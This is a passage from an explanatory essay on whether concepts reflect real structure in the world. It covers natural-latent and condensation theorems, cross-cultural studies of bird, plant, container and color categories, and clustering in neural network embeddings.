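So one bird is good evidence about another. But if she had already read in a guidebook that 90% of the species are brown, the chance that the second bird was brown would have been 90% before and after she saw the first. Once she knows the share of brown birds, one bird's color gives her no more information about another's.

Wentworth thinks the concept "tree" points to a summary of this kind, which contains whatever we can learn about other trees from particular trees. Nobody knows the whole summary, but people can still reason as if there were one. His account also allows for the independence Yudkowsky describes, where many of an animal's features are roughly independent once we know it is a dog. Different dogs are also roughly independent of each other once we know what dogs are generally like.

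### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned this idea into theorems. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains how the two parts are related by positing a *latent variable*, a quantity that is not observed. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's latent variable determines hers, so that she can translate her concept into his terms.

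They define two conditions for a latent variable, L:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given L, so P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
- *Redundancy*: either observable alone is enough to determine L, so L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. Either is easy to meet alone, but a mediator may contain too much information and a redundant variable too little. For example, X₁ itself is always a mediator, because once we know X₁, looking at it again tells us nothing more about X₂. A constant is always redundant, because we know its value without looking at anything.

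The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, information can get from X₁ to X₂ only through the mediator, so the mediator must contain anything that we can learn from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

With two observables, X₁ and X₂, there is a short proof that a mediator M determines any redundant variable R. Fix a value of M, and let p be the chance that R then has some particular value, r. We can read R from X₁ or from X₂, and the two readings always agree, so the chance that both are r is p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know M, so the two readings are too, and the chance that both are r is p × p. Therefore p = p², so p is either 0 or 1. This holds for every r, so once we know M, there is no uncertainty left about R.

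Suppose Alice and Bob each have a natural latent for the same two observables. Hers is a mediator and his is redundant, so hers determines his. By the same argument, his determines hers. The two latents therefore contain the same information, though Alice and Bob may label it differently, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Bob's latent variable determines Alice's natural latent as long as it is a mediator, even if it isn't natural. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. For her variable to be a function of his in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

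None of this involves distances. Switching from pints to quarts regrouped the milkman's customers, but it can't change which variables are independent or which ones determine others.

### Odd and even again

Yudkowsky's example of two numbers meets both conditions exactly. X runs from 1 to 8 and Y from 1 to 4, and they are either both odd or both even, with all 16 possible combinations equally likely. Here are some candidates for a natural latent:

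| Candidate | Information in bits | Makes X and Y independent? | Can be read from either number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | no | yes |
| Whether X is above 4 | 1 | no | no |
| Whether the numbers are odd or even | 1 | yes | yes |
| Odd or even, and whether X is above 4 | 2 | yes | no |
| X itself | 3 | yes | no |

Only parity (whether the numbers are odd or even) meets both conditions. Every mediator determines parity, as the theorem requires. For instance, someone who knows X knows whether X is odd.

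A person who had never heard of odd and even numbers could still discover parity by recording which values occur together. She would find that 1, 3, 5 and 7 for X occur only with 1 and 3 for Y, and the other values of X only with the other values of Y. She would find the same two groups if someone replaced the numbers with names of fruit. Whether these combinations formed clusters when we drew them on half a chessboard depended on which states we placed side by side, but parity is the natural latent in either drawing. In this case the data do supply the feature, at least for someone who already treats X and Y as separate variables.

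But a natural latent is not always the most useful thing to know. Davis's courier, who has to work out how far to drive, would rather know whether the house number is above 4. If X is the house number, whether it is above 4 isn't a natural latent, because Y gives no information about it. People's purposes still determine which variables are worth naming.

### Temperature and other approximate cases

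Parity is an exact natural latent here because X and Y always have the same parity. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the observables obey some strict constraint and are otherwise independent. Suppose instead that X and Y differ in parity 10% of the time. Then no exact natural latent exists. The parity of X is still a mediator, but someone who sees only Y will guess it wrong 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a 1-bit variable. If X and Y differ in parity only 1% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits, and it seems fair to call parity an approximate natural latent.

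Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of an approximate natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Collisions between molecules scramble nearly everything else, so once we know the temperature, knowing the exact motions of molecules in one chunk barely helps us predict those in a distant chunk. If alien physicists made the same predictions about these chunks and had a concept that fully explained how the chunks are related, that concept would therefore have to determine the temperature, at least approximately.

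Single observations often contain too little information for redundancy. If the naturalist judges the species' most common color from one bird, she will be wrong 10% of the time, but if she goes by the majority in a flock of five, she will be wrong only 1% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell also group observations in their example of a biased die, comparing the first 500 rolls with the next 500.

Small errors in the theorem's conditions lead to only small errors in its conclusion. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the experiment with the same coin. The two results nearly always match, so knowing the second batch of flips leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that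 result.

### What Alice and Bob must already agree on

Wentworth developed this mathematics to support a broader conjecture, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) summarize it in *Natural Abstractions* as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, describes these abstractions as relatively low-dimensional summaries of information relevant for prediction.

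Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why different minds might adopt natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, which should suit a mind with limited memory. It is also the largest redundant variable, which should suit a mind that often has incomplete evidence. Both reasons are plausible, but they aren't part of the theorem. Whether trained neural networks develop similar concepts is an empirical question.

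The theorem also depends on strong assumptions, including that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Quine worried that two theories could make identical predictions while positing very different things, and the theorem limits how much such theories can differ. But it doesn't help with Goodman's riddle. People who speak of green and people who speak of grue can apply Carnap's rule to the same emerald and make different predictions about the next one, so they don't satisfy the assumption of shared predictions.

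Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into observables. Suppose Alice records X and Y as before. Bob first records whether the numbers are odd or even, then which of the eight pairs with that parity came up. They describe the same 16 outcomes and give them the same probabilities. But Bob's two observables are independent, so his only natural latent is a constant. Parity is one of his raw observations, and he has no reason to posit it as a hidden variable that explains the other.

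Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same objection to Wentworth's earlier work. Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them. On this view it would be perverse, for example, to use a variable that mixes the states of five widely separated patches of space. One of the critics was not convinced, because physicists reasonably describe a large group of particles by its center of mass and each particle's position relative to that center, and each of these quantities depends on particles that may be far apart.

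Wentworth's reply works well for a gas, where a chunk is whatever is in a given region. It is less helpful for everyday categories, whose members don't occupy one region. Fish, for instance, are scattered through every ocean, with water and seaweed between them.

### Gathering the dogs

This leads to a circularity objection. To find out what dogs are generally like, we could compare two random groups of a thousand dogs each. A single dog won't do, because it may have lost a leg. Whatever we can learn about dogs in general from either group is a candidate for the natural latent. But to gather the groups, we already have to know which animals are dogs.

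Wentworth answers that a circular definition can still contain information. If someone says that y is twice x and that x is half of y, the second statement only repeats the first, and x could be anything. But if y is twice x and x is y minus 3, then x must be 3 and y must be 6, even though each statement defines one number in terms of the other.

Clustering algorithms solve the same kind of problem. One statement says which animals belong to a group, given what the group is like, and the other says what the group is like, given which animals belong to it. Suppose the six animals in a shelter weigh 3, 4, 5, 29, 30 and 31 kilograms, and we want two groups. We can start with a bad guess, that one group averages 3 kilograms and the other 4. Then we take these steps:

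1. Put each animal in the group with the nearer average. The 3-kilogram animal is alone, and the other five have a new average of 19.8.
2. Do the same with the new averages, 3 and 19.8. The three light animals now form one group and the three heavy ones the other, with averages of 4 and 30.
3. Repeat the process, and nothing changes.

If we start with 30 and 31 instead, we get the same groups. We didn't have to know beforehand which animals were cats and which were dogs.

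This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it relies on distances and on our decision to look for two groups. The algorithm would also have split six evenly spaced weights into two groups, so reaching a stable answer doesn't show that there is a gap. Wentworth has in mind a probabilistic version. For bell-shaped clusters, it looks for groups whose members are independent given the group's average and spread, so we don't have to choose a metric separately, but we still have to assume a shape for the clusters. He also grants that different starting points can lead to different answers, though he expects only a few, which mostly agree.

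One reader accepted that a cluster could define itself in this way but thought the choice of features was still circular. We could measure countless things about an animal, and we pick its genome, fur and bark because we already know what dogs are like. Wentworth agreed that this is a separate problem. He answered that the exact list of features hardly matters, because dogs form a cluster whether we compare genomes or a mixture of faces, fur and barks.

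That may be true of dogs, whose shared ancestry makes them alike in many ways. But Davis's dolphins cluster with the fish or the mammals depending on which features we compare. And if we counted every possible property equally, as in Watanabe's theorem, no two animals would be more alike than any other two. So the dog cluster is robust across the features people would consider measuring, but we still have to explain why people consider those features.

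Another reader pointed out that everyday objects don't meet the redundancy condition, because a single atom of a dog could just as well belong to a cat or an elephant. Wentworth agreed that the condition is too strict for most everyday concepts. But he thought a condition requiring us to look at nearly all the atoms would be too weak, because we can recognize a dog when much of it is hidden. He had not found a satisfactory condition in between.

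### Infinitely many windows

Nate Soares, who had argued with Davis about dolphins, reviewed Wentworth's earlier work in 2023. He liked its aim, which he illustrated with the problem of predicting the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a long time. Someone who knew the starting state almost perfectly, and had enough computing power, could simulate the whole gas. Everyone else, however clever, can do no better than an estimate based on the average energy. Even a much more intelligent mind would therefore need the concept of energy. Soares hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" might be similar.

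But Soares thought Wentworth had oversold the mathematics. One theorem applied only to an infinite number of variables, whereas a category such as windows has finitely many members. Another assumed that a small summary of the data exists, but Soares wanted to know why such summaries are so common. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. Chan, Lang and Jenner had also criticized the reliance on infinite limits and the lack of major experiments.

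The objection about infinity doesn't apply to the 2025 theorem, which holds for as few as two observables and has explicit limits on the error. The theorem doesn't explain why natural latents should be common, and Wentworth and Lorell say that one doesn't always exist.

Soares also suspected that if we loosen the definition enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and which ones a mind uses will depend on how it is built and what it wants. One of Wentworth's examples supports this. Suppose an artist draws random green and purple lines, and a second artist copies only the green ones and adds new purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures, since we can identify them from either picture and nothing else connects the two. Yet hardly anyone would need a word for them. The theorem guarantees agreement between people who compare the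 same two things, but it doesn't determine which two things they compare.

### Notebooks at an information desk

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* is a more general attempt to show that good concepts must agree. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) imagines clerks at an information desk who look up the answers to visitors' questions in a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the goal is to fetch as little text as possible. Questions about fluid mechanics and about population dynamics both require differential equations. If the equations have their own notebook with both tags, instead of being copied into two notebooks, the clerk fetches them only once for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

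Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, works through a small example. A coin flip chooses a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. A single word contains 2 bits of information, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. All three words together contain only 4 bits, because they share the topic. Here is the cost in bits of answering questions about the words under three arrangements:

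| Arrangement | One word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in full in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic in a notebook with tags for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic in a notebook with tags for words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

In the second arrangement, the clerk fetches as little as possible for every question. In the third, the notebook for word 1 must also include the topic, so the clerk sometimes fetches the topic twice.

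The topic is also a natural latent here, because any one word reveals it and the words are otherwise unrelated. But condensation can also handle concepts that only some of the observables share, such as the differential equations common to fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Eisenstat proved that if two arrangements both come close to the lowest possible score for every question, they must approximately correspond. Kirchner adds that this correspondence applies to the total information in a notebook and all those with broader tags, which the two arrangements may divide among those notebooks differently.

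Demski lists several weaknesses. A perfect arrangement doesn't always exist, and the theory leaves out how much work it takes to compute an answer from the notebooks. The rule that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is also hard to justify, except that it leads to good theorems.

*Research directions in condensation* (2026) calls for less artificial examples and describes a case where concepts don't match one to one. In this case, a path moves up or down at random at each step. One person might summarize it by its height at steps 25, 50 and 75, and another by its height at steps 20, 40 and 70, with each adding more steps for finer detail. The two summaries share no entries, but a few entries from one are enough to estimate any entry in the other. Two people could therefore understand each other very well without sharing any concepts.

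Kirchner also used the cost measure to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models. The results depended on what counted as an observable. With the openings of children's stories, one method found a concept covering the phrase "once upon a time there was a", whose words always come in the same positions. With random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner suspects that word position was the wrong observable there, and that grammatical units might work better. These experiments show that the measure can be calculated, but Kirchner has not yet tested whether two good arrangements agree.

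According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants to explain what different minds have in common without assuming that. Demski notes that the mathematics still determines a correct set of concepts when its conditions hold, but only relative to a given list of observables, which Demski prefers to think of as questions that interest us. This is close to Davis's view, with people choosing the questions and the data determining which concepts answer them most efficiently. Two communities that ask different questions about the same animals could both organize their knowledge perfectly and still end up with different concepts.

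## Whether different peoples draw the same categories

Anthropologists and linguists have studied how much categories differ between communities. If people discover categories, peoples who have never met should share many of them, but if categories are conventions, they should vary about as widely as wedding customs do.

Agreement between peoples is weaker evidence that categories are discovered than it seems. Almost everyone would group rotting meat with other disgusting things, but only because people share a sense of smell and fall ill from the same bacteria; a vulture would group it with food. All peoples have much the same eyes, bodies and needs, so they could agree even on categories that would be no use to any other animal. Disagreement doesn't settle the question either, because two communities can notice the same gap between clusters and only one of them may have a reason to talk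 about it.

If people draw categories along the gaps between things, different peoples should agree more about birds than about containers or colors. Wide gaps separate most of the bird species in any one forest, while bottles shade into jars and the visible spectrum has no gaps.

### Birds, trees and caterpillars

In 1928 the German biologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea with the help of local hunters. He counted 137 species. The hunters had 136 names and failed to separate only two species, which look very similar. In 1966 the American scientist Jared Diamond reported a similar match among the Fore, another New Guinea people, who had 110 names for 120 species.

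The hunters had named the birds independently of zoologists, so Mayr took the match as evidence that species are real. But both groups rely on human sight and hearing, which could also explain why they agree. The better evidence is that different species rarely interbreed, which keeps them distinct regardless of how people perceive them. The match is also easiest to find among birds living in one place. Across a whole island, a bird's plumage may change gradually from valley to valley, and zoologists then disagree about where one species ends.

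Plants match less well. In 1966 the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven compared 200 plant names in Tzeltal, a Maya language of southern Mexico, with botanical species. Only about a third of the names matched exactly one species, and the researchers concluded that folk and scientific classification had little in common. By 1974 they had studied far more plants and had separated the middle level of Tzeltal classification, with groups about as broad as "oak", from the finer divisions below it. Of 471 middle-level groups, 61% matched exactly one species, and most of the others covered several. Berlin came to think that people everywhere recognize much the same groups at this level.

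Gregory Murphy gives a similar summary in his interview with The MIT Press Reader. Peoples in different parts of the world tend to form categories at about the level of the biological genus, such as oaks, sparrows, trout and roses. They differ more over narrower and broader groups. (A genus often has only one local species, in which case the two levels pick out the same plants or animals.)

The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues compared the Itza' Maya of Guatemala with students in Michigan. Each group sorted cards naming local mammals into piles, then merged or split the piles to make a family tree. The Itza' tree correlated with the evolutionary one at 0.81 and the students' at 0.75. For the broader groups of mammals alone, both correlations fell to about 0.5.

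They also asked people how far they would extend a new fact. If all the red oaks in a forest can catch some disease, for example, can all oaks catch it, or all trees? Both groups were much less willing to generalize to trees than to oaks. The students' answers are surprising, because Rosch had found that the basic level for Americans like them was "tree", not "oak". Atran suspects that people are born expecting living things to come in kinds about as broad as "oak". If he is right, some of the agreement between cultures comes from human minds, though such an expectation probably wouldn't have evolved if it usually misled people.

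Above the middle level, folk categories often have little to do with ancestry. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, but people in many cultures put oaks and pines together as trees. The Kalam of New Guinea have a word, *yakt*, that covers flying birds and bats but leaves out the cassowary, a flightless bird that can be as tall as a person. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer explained the exclusion partly by the cassowary's odd anatomy and partly by its place in Kalam life, where hunters treat it as a kind of relative.

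Below the middle level, people make finer distinctions where they have a use for them. Murphy says farmers need to know which corn to plant and which to feed to animals, while to everyone else it is all corn. The anthropologist Eugene Hunn found that Tzeltal speakers distinguish 16 kinds of caterpillar but lump the adult butterflies and moths together. Some caterpillars are good to eat and others sting or ruin crops, but none of this is true of the adults. Hunn thought Berlin had underrated usefulness. His example supports this because a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes belong to the same species, so the gaps between species exist at both stages, but Tzeltal speakers name them only among the caterpillars.

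### Jars, bottles and *frascos*

People can name things differently even when they agree about which things are alike. In 1999 the psychologist Barbara Malt and her colleagues asked speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese to name 60 ordinary containers from pictures. The English speakers mainly used seven names, the Chinese speakers five and the Spanish speakers 15. The largest Chinese category held 40 containers, made up of all 19 that the Americans called jars, 13 of the 16 they called bottles and eight they called "containers". The Spanish speakers used seven different names for the 16 bottles.

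The researchers also asked people to sort the pictures into piles by overall similarity. They counted two containers as more alike the more often people put them in the same pile. These similarity scores correlated at around 0.9 between languages, far more closely than the names did.

A researcher who had looked only at the names would have wrongly concluded that Chinese and American shoppers see containers very differently. Malt and her colleagues thought that history explained much of the difference in names. People name a new container after an older one it resembles, then name the next after that one, and after several steps a single word covers things that look little alike. Speakers of another language start from different containers and end up with different groups. Names for seats also differ. English speakers separate seats for one person (chairs) from seats for several (sofas),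 while Chinese speakers separate hard seats from upholstered ones.

This fits the idea that people have more choice in where to draw boundaries when things are more evenly spread, since manufacturers can make almost any shape between a bottle and a jar. The agreement on similarity is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because all three groups live among mass-produced goods and may have learned the same things about them. But it does show that people who judge similarity in the same way can still draw different boundaries.

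### Colors on a lumpy ball

Color is a harder test, because there are no gaps between colors. In 1969 Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay compared 20 languages and proposed that languages gain color words in a fixed order. A language with two terms separates dark from light. The next term is for red, followed by green and yellow, then blue, then the rest.

Critics wanted more data, especially from people outside industrial societies. The World Color Survey collected it between 1976 and 1980. As *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes, researchers interviewed an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. They showed each person 330 colored chips, one at a time, and asked them to name the color. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black to white.

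The languages vary widely in how many color words they have, but their words tend to center on similar colors. In 2007, Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal offered an explanation using a three-dimensional color space called CIELAB, in which the distance between two nearby colors roughly matches how different they look. The chips form an irregular ball in this space, with bulges where people can see especially vivid colors, such as light yellow.

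If the ball were perfectly round, rotating any division of its surface would give an equally good one. On a lumpy ball, some positions are better than others. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal measured how good a color-naming system is by scoring every pair of chips. Each pair adds its similarity to the total if the two chips have the same name, and its dissimilarity if they don't. A system therefore scores well if it groups similar colors and separates dissimilar ones.

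A computer searched for the best systems with three, four, five and six color categories, and each resembled the systems of some of the surveyed languages. The researchers also shifted all the boundaries of each real system around the circle of hues. For about three-quarters of the languages, the actual system scored higher than any shifted version.

The measure works less well for larger vocabularies. In *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, Jraissati and Douven (2017) applied it to eleven categories, the number used in most industrialized societies, and got unsatisfactory results. Their results for seven to ten categories were mixed. They suggest that other criteria begin to matter as people add color words.

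### The price of another word

The 2007 measure also takes the number of words as given, so it can't show whether a vocabulary is worth its size. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, addressed this with the *information bottleneck*, a general method for compressing information while keeping what matters. A speaker sees a color and picks a word, and a listener uses the word to guess the color. The best vocabulary has the lowest value of

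F = I(M;W) − β × I(W;U)

Here M is what the speaker has in mind, W is the word and U is the color itself. M and U differ because perception is imprecise, so a speaker who has seen one shade can't entirely rule out its neighbors. I is mutual information. I(M;W) measures the *complexity* of the vocabulary, or how many bits about the speaker's thought go into choosing a word. I(W;U) measures its *accuracy*, or how many bits the listener learns about the color. β sets the weight given to accuracy.

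Suppose there are only four equally common shades: scarlet, crimson, navy and azure. A speaker who sees one of them is 70% sure which it is and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is the other shade of red or blue. Here are four possible vocabularies:

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F if β = 2 | F if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
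| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 | −1 | −9 |
| One word for scarlet and navy, one for crimson and azure | 1 | 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.19 |
| A word for each shade | 2 | 1.12 | −0.24 | −9.19 |

"Red" and "blue" are the best choice when β is 2. Separate words for all four shades add one bit of complexity but only 0.12 bits of accuracy, so they are worth having only if β is above about 8.4. The vocabulary that pairs scarlet with navy is as complex as "red" and "blue" but conveys almost nothing, so it is worse whatever β is.

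Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* that no vocabulary does better than a single word for everything if β is 1 or less. A word can't carry more information about the color than about the speaker's thought, so the information gained from a distinction, weighted by β, never exceeds the complexity it adds. A very large β favors a separate word for every color.

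Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated the best possible accuracy at each level of complexity and compared it with color naming in the World Color Survey languages and American English. All the languages came close to the limit. The best-fitting β, the weight given to accuracy relative to simplicity, was slightly above 1 for each language and averaged 1.03, so speakers seem to value accuracy a little more than simplicity.

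To test whether any sensible vocabulary would come close to the limit, the researchers compared each language's system with 39 variants made by rotating it through the hues. The real system did better than all of its variants in 93% of the languages, and better than most of them in the rest.

The method also predicts that good categories have soft edges. As β rises, new categories emerge gradually, and speakers of a language near such a transition should disagree about what to call some colors. This happens in several languages where a word for blue seems to be emerging. The predicted order in which categories appear roughly matches Berlin and Kay's, but the method wrongly predicts an early word for yellow, whereas the simplest real vocabularies have words for black, white and red.

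The good fit partly depends on an assumption about how often people need to mention each color. The researchers estimated this from the naming data themselves, though they tested the estimate on languages they had left out. The average mismatch between real and predicted systems was 0.18, where 0 means identical, and it rose to 0.39 when they assumed people mention every color equally often. So even for color, a good boundary depends partly on what people want to talk about.

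*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies the same approach to words for containers and animals, and reports that a series of efficient vocabularies captures aspects of the order in which languages add animal categories. Malt's speakers could therefore differ widely in how they name bottles and jars without any of them having an inefficient system.

### What the chips leave out

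Some anthropologists think the World Color Survey found agreement partly because its chips differed only in color, so people had to sort them by color. In 1955 Harold Conklin described how the Hanunóo of the Philippines use four words that at first seem to mean black, white, red and green. But the word for green also means wet or fresh, and the word for red also means dry. The Hanunóo use the word for green to describe a piece of newly cut bamboo that is brown, shiny and wet.

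This difference would disappear on a dry chip. Conklin's example seriously weakens the survey as evidence that different peoples select the same features, because the researchers had already selected them. It weakens less the finding that people sort colors efficiently when they sort by color alone.

Debi Roberson and her colleagues found evidence in 2000 that color words also affect how people judge colors. The Berinmo of New Guinea have five basic color terms. Their language doesn't separate green from blue, but it does separate *nol* from *wor*, a boundary that falls among colors English speakers would mostly call green or yellow. In memory tests, Berinmo speakers were better at telling apart colors on opposite sides of the *nol*-*wor* boundary, while English speakers were better at telling green from blue. If words can shift judgments of similarity in this way, those judgments are not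 an entirely independent test of the words.

Not every community has a shared system of color terms. The Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, gave no name for many colors and agreed on few of the rest. But Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found the familiar categories of other languages in an early form, scattered among speakers so that one person might have a word another lacked. This suggests that people can be drawn toward the same categories before their community has settled on any.

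Most of the agreement on color can be explained without natural boundaries between colors in the world outside the eye. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* examines how colors stimulate the eye's cone cells as a possible source of this agreement. In computer simulations, separate populations invented color words by playing naming games. They arrived at similar categories when the simulated speakers had human limits on telling hues apart, but not without those limits. A species with different eyes would have a differently shaped color space and could divide it just as efficiently in other places.

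### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors treats a concept as a region of a *conceptual space*, whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, saturation and brightness. His general theory of why some divisions of such a space are better than others led to his idea that natural concepts are convex. If green is convex, every color between two greens is also green.

Prototypes explain where convex regions could come from. Suppose each color word has one best example, and people call every color by the name of the nearest one. The boundary between any two of these words is then flat. The red region is what remains after drawing such a boundary against every other prototype. Each boundary leaves a convex region, and the overlap of convex regions is always convex. A person therefore needs to remember only a few points to divide the whole space. (This holds for ordinary straight-line distance. If we add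 up the differences in each coordinate instead, the regions may not be convex.)

Gerhard Jäger found in 2010 that the color categories in the World Color Survey are convex or nearly so. But convexity rules out too little. As Scholz and Vosgerau point out, even "not black" is probably a convex region of color space. In 2019 Gärdenfors and the philosopher Igor Douven therefore asked what a good engineer would want from a set of concepts. The set should be small enough to remember but large enough to make useful distinctions. Each concept should have a prototype that represents its members well, prototypes of different concepts should be easy to tell apart, and people should be able to learn the concepts from a few examples.

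These aims can conflict. The most representative red is near the middle of its region, but moving the prototypes away from one another may make them easier to tell apart. Douven and Gärdenfors regard natural concepts as those that best balance these aims.

Scholz and Vosgerau think this explains "cognitive sparseness", their term for how people get from countless possible concepts to a manageable few, but not why those few should match anything outside the mind. Douven and Gärdenfors, like Quine, appeal to evolution, but Scholz and Vosgerau reply that a useful concept can still misrepresent the world. Our color concepts, for example, divide a spectrum that is physically continuous.

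They propose adding a test based on what people learn by acting on the world. Some regularities depend on custom, such as eating spaghetti with a fork and spoon, while others hold regardless of custom, such as the fact that nobody can carry a long rod sideways through a narrow door. Scientific measurement is a careful way of finding the second kind. The proposal seems right for color, where the space itself comes from human perception. It matters less for Mayr's birds, because zoologists can measure bodies and DNA and observe which birds mate.

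### How many good answers?

Douven also worried that a space might have several equally good divisions, for instance if rotating a division did not make it worse. He answered that the best divisions would still be a tiny fraction of those possible. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) shows that color still has many good divisions.

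They made hundreds of artificial systems with three to ten words by choosing prototypes at random from the color chips and letting the use of each word fade with distance from its prototype. All these systems came close to the information-bottleneck limit, and they tended to be more efficient than real languages. Yet 38% of them were unlike any language in the World Color Survey. (Part of their advantage may be that they are tidier. Data from real speakers include mistakes and disagreements, which rotating a language's system doesn't remove.)

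Efficiency alone therefore can't explain why human vocabularies resemble one another as much as they do. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from how people pass words on. They simulated this with pairs of small neural networks, one as speaker and the other as listener. Each new speaker learned from 300 examples produced by the previous one, and the pair then practiced identifying colors by name. Over many generations, color vocabularies that started out efficient but unlike any human one came to resemble human ones more closely. Their average distance from the nearest surveyed language fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

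Learning and communication were both necessary. With learning alone, the vocabularies became too simple, and about 6% ended up with a single word covering all colors. With communication alone, they became more complex than the surveyed languages. With both, most three-word systems also resembled real three-word languages, which the information bottleneck had wrongly predicted would have a yellow category. A smaller group developed the predicted system. Real languages may have settled on a slightly less efficient system because it was easier to reach.

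Categories can also be convex and easy to learn without being especially efficient, as Carlsson and colleagues found when they divided the chips into vertical strips by hue, ignoring lightness.

People with three color words thus have some freedom in where to put the boundaries, even if they have the same color vision and want to talk about the same colors. But there are more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways to assign three words to 330 chips, and almost all of them scatter each word across the whole range of colors. With those assignments, a listener would learn almost nothing from a word about which chip the speaker had seen.

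## Whether neural networks form human categories without being given them

The peoples in those surveys all have human eyes and needs, but an artificial neural network has neither. If a network groups fish together without labels identifying which animals are fish, the similarity is probably in the data. But people choose the data and the training task, and they can pass on their categories through either.

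An image network starts with the brightness values of a photograph's pixels and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to the results. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the final output closer to some target. The list of numbers in one of the last layers is the photograph's *embedding*. In VGG-16, a widely studied network from 2014, this list has 4,096 entries, so each photograph becomes a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Nobody picks or names these dimensions. Training therefore supplies the features and distances that anyone using Yudkowsky's thingspace has to get from somewhere else.

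To find out whether the points form human categories, researchers run a clustering algorithm on them and compare the result with labels that the algorithm hasn't used. Suppose it sorts 30 photographs into three clusters:

| | Cats | Dogs | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The clusters have no names, so researchers pair them with the classes in whichever way gives the most matches. Here 9 cats, 7 dogs and 10 trucks match, which is 26 out of 30, or 87%. Another common score, *adjusted mutual information*, needs no pairing. It measures how much you can learn about the labels from the clusters, where 0 is the score expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

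### Clusters that come from the labels

The clear clusters that usually form in a network trained on labeled photographs are poor evidence that the categories existed independently of the labels. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three designs on seven collections of images, and kept training them after they classified almost every training image correctly. The embeddings of each class then shrank toward their average. These class averages moved as far apart as they could while staying equally far from one another. By the end, the last layer assigned each image to the class with the nearest average, as a person would on the prototype view.

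In *neural collapse*, the network's average representations of C classes spread out until the cosine of the angle between any two, measured from their common center, approaches −1/(C − 1). For cats, dogs and trucks that is −1/2, or 120 degrees, so the averages form an equilateral triangle, with cats as far from dogs as from trucks. Training on the labels has created the clusters and erased the greater similarity between cats and dogs.

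In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that neural networks can learn to reproduce labels assigned to their training images at random. A network could presumably also learn to group herring, dragonflies and asteroids together if enough training images of them had the same label.

New images are a better test than training images, because a network can't label them from memory. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that neural collapse doesn't carry over to test images, and that in several settings networks that collapsed more in training did worse on test images. If a network trained with labels sorts new photographs correctly, its categories must have some visible pattern. That doesn't show that gaps separate the categories, since a network can also learn to tell tall people from short ones, even though height varies continuously.

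### Training without labels

In *self-supervised learning*, the target comes from the image itself. For example, a network may have to fill in missing patches of a photograph, as *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025) explains. The DINO family of networks, which Meta introduced in 2021, uses a method called self-distillation. It needs two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", and repeats these steps:

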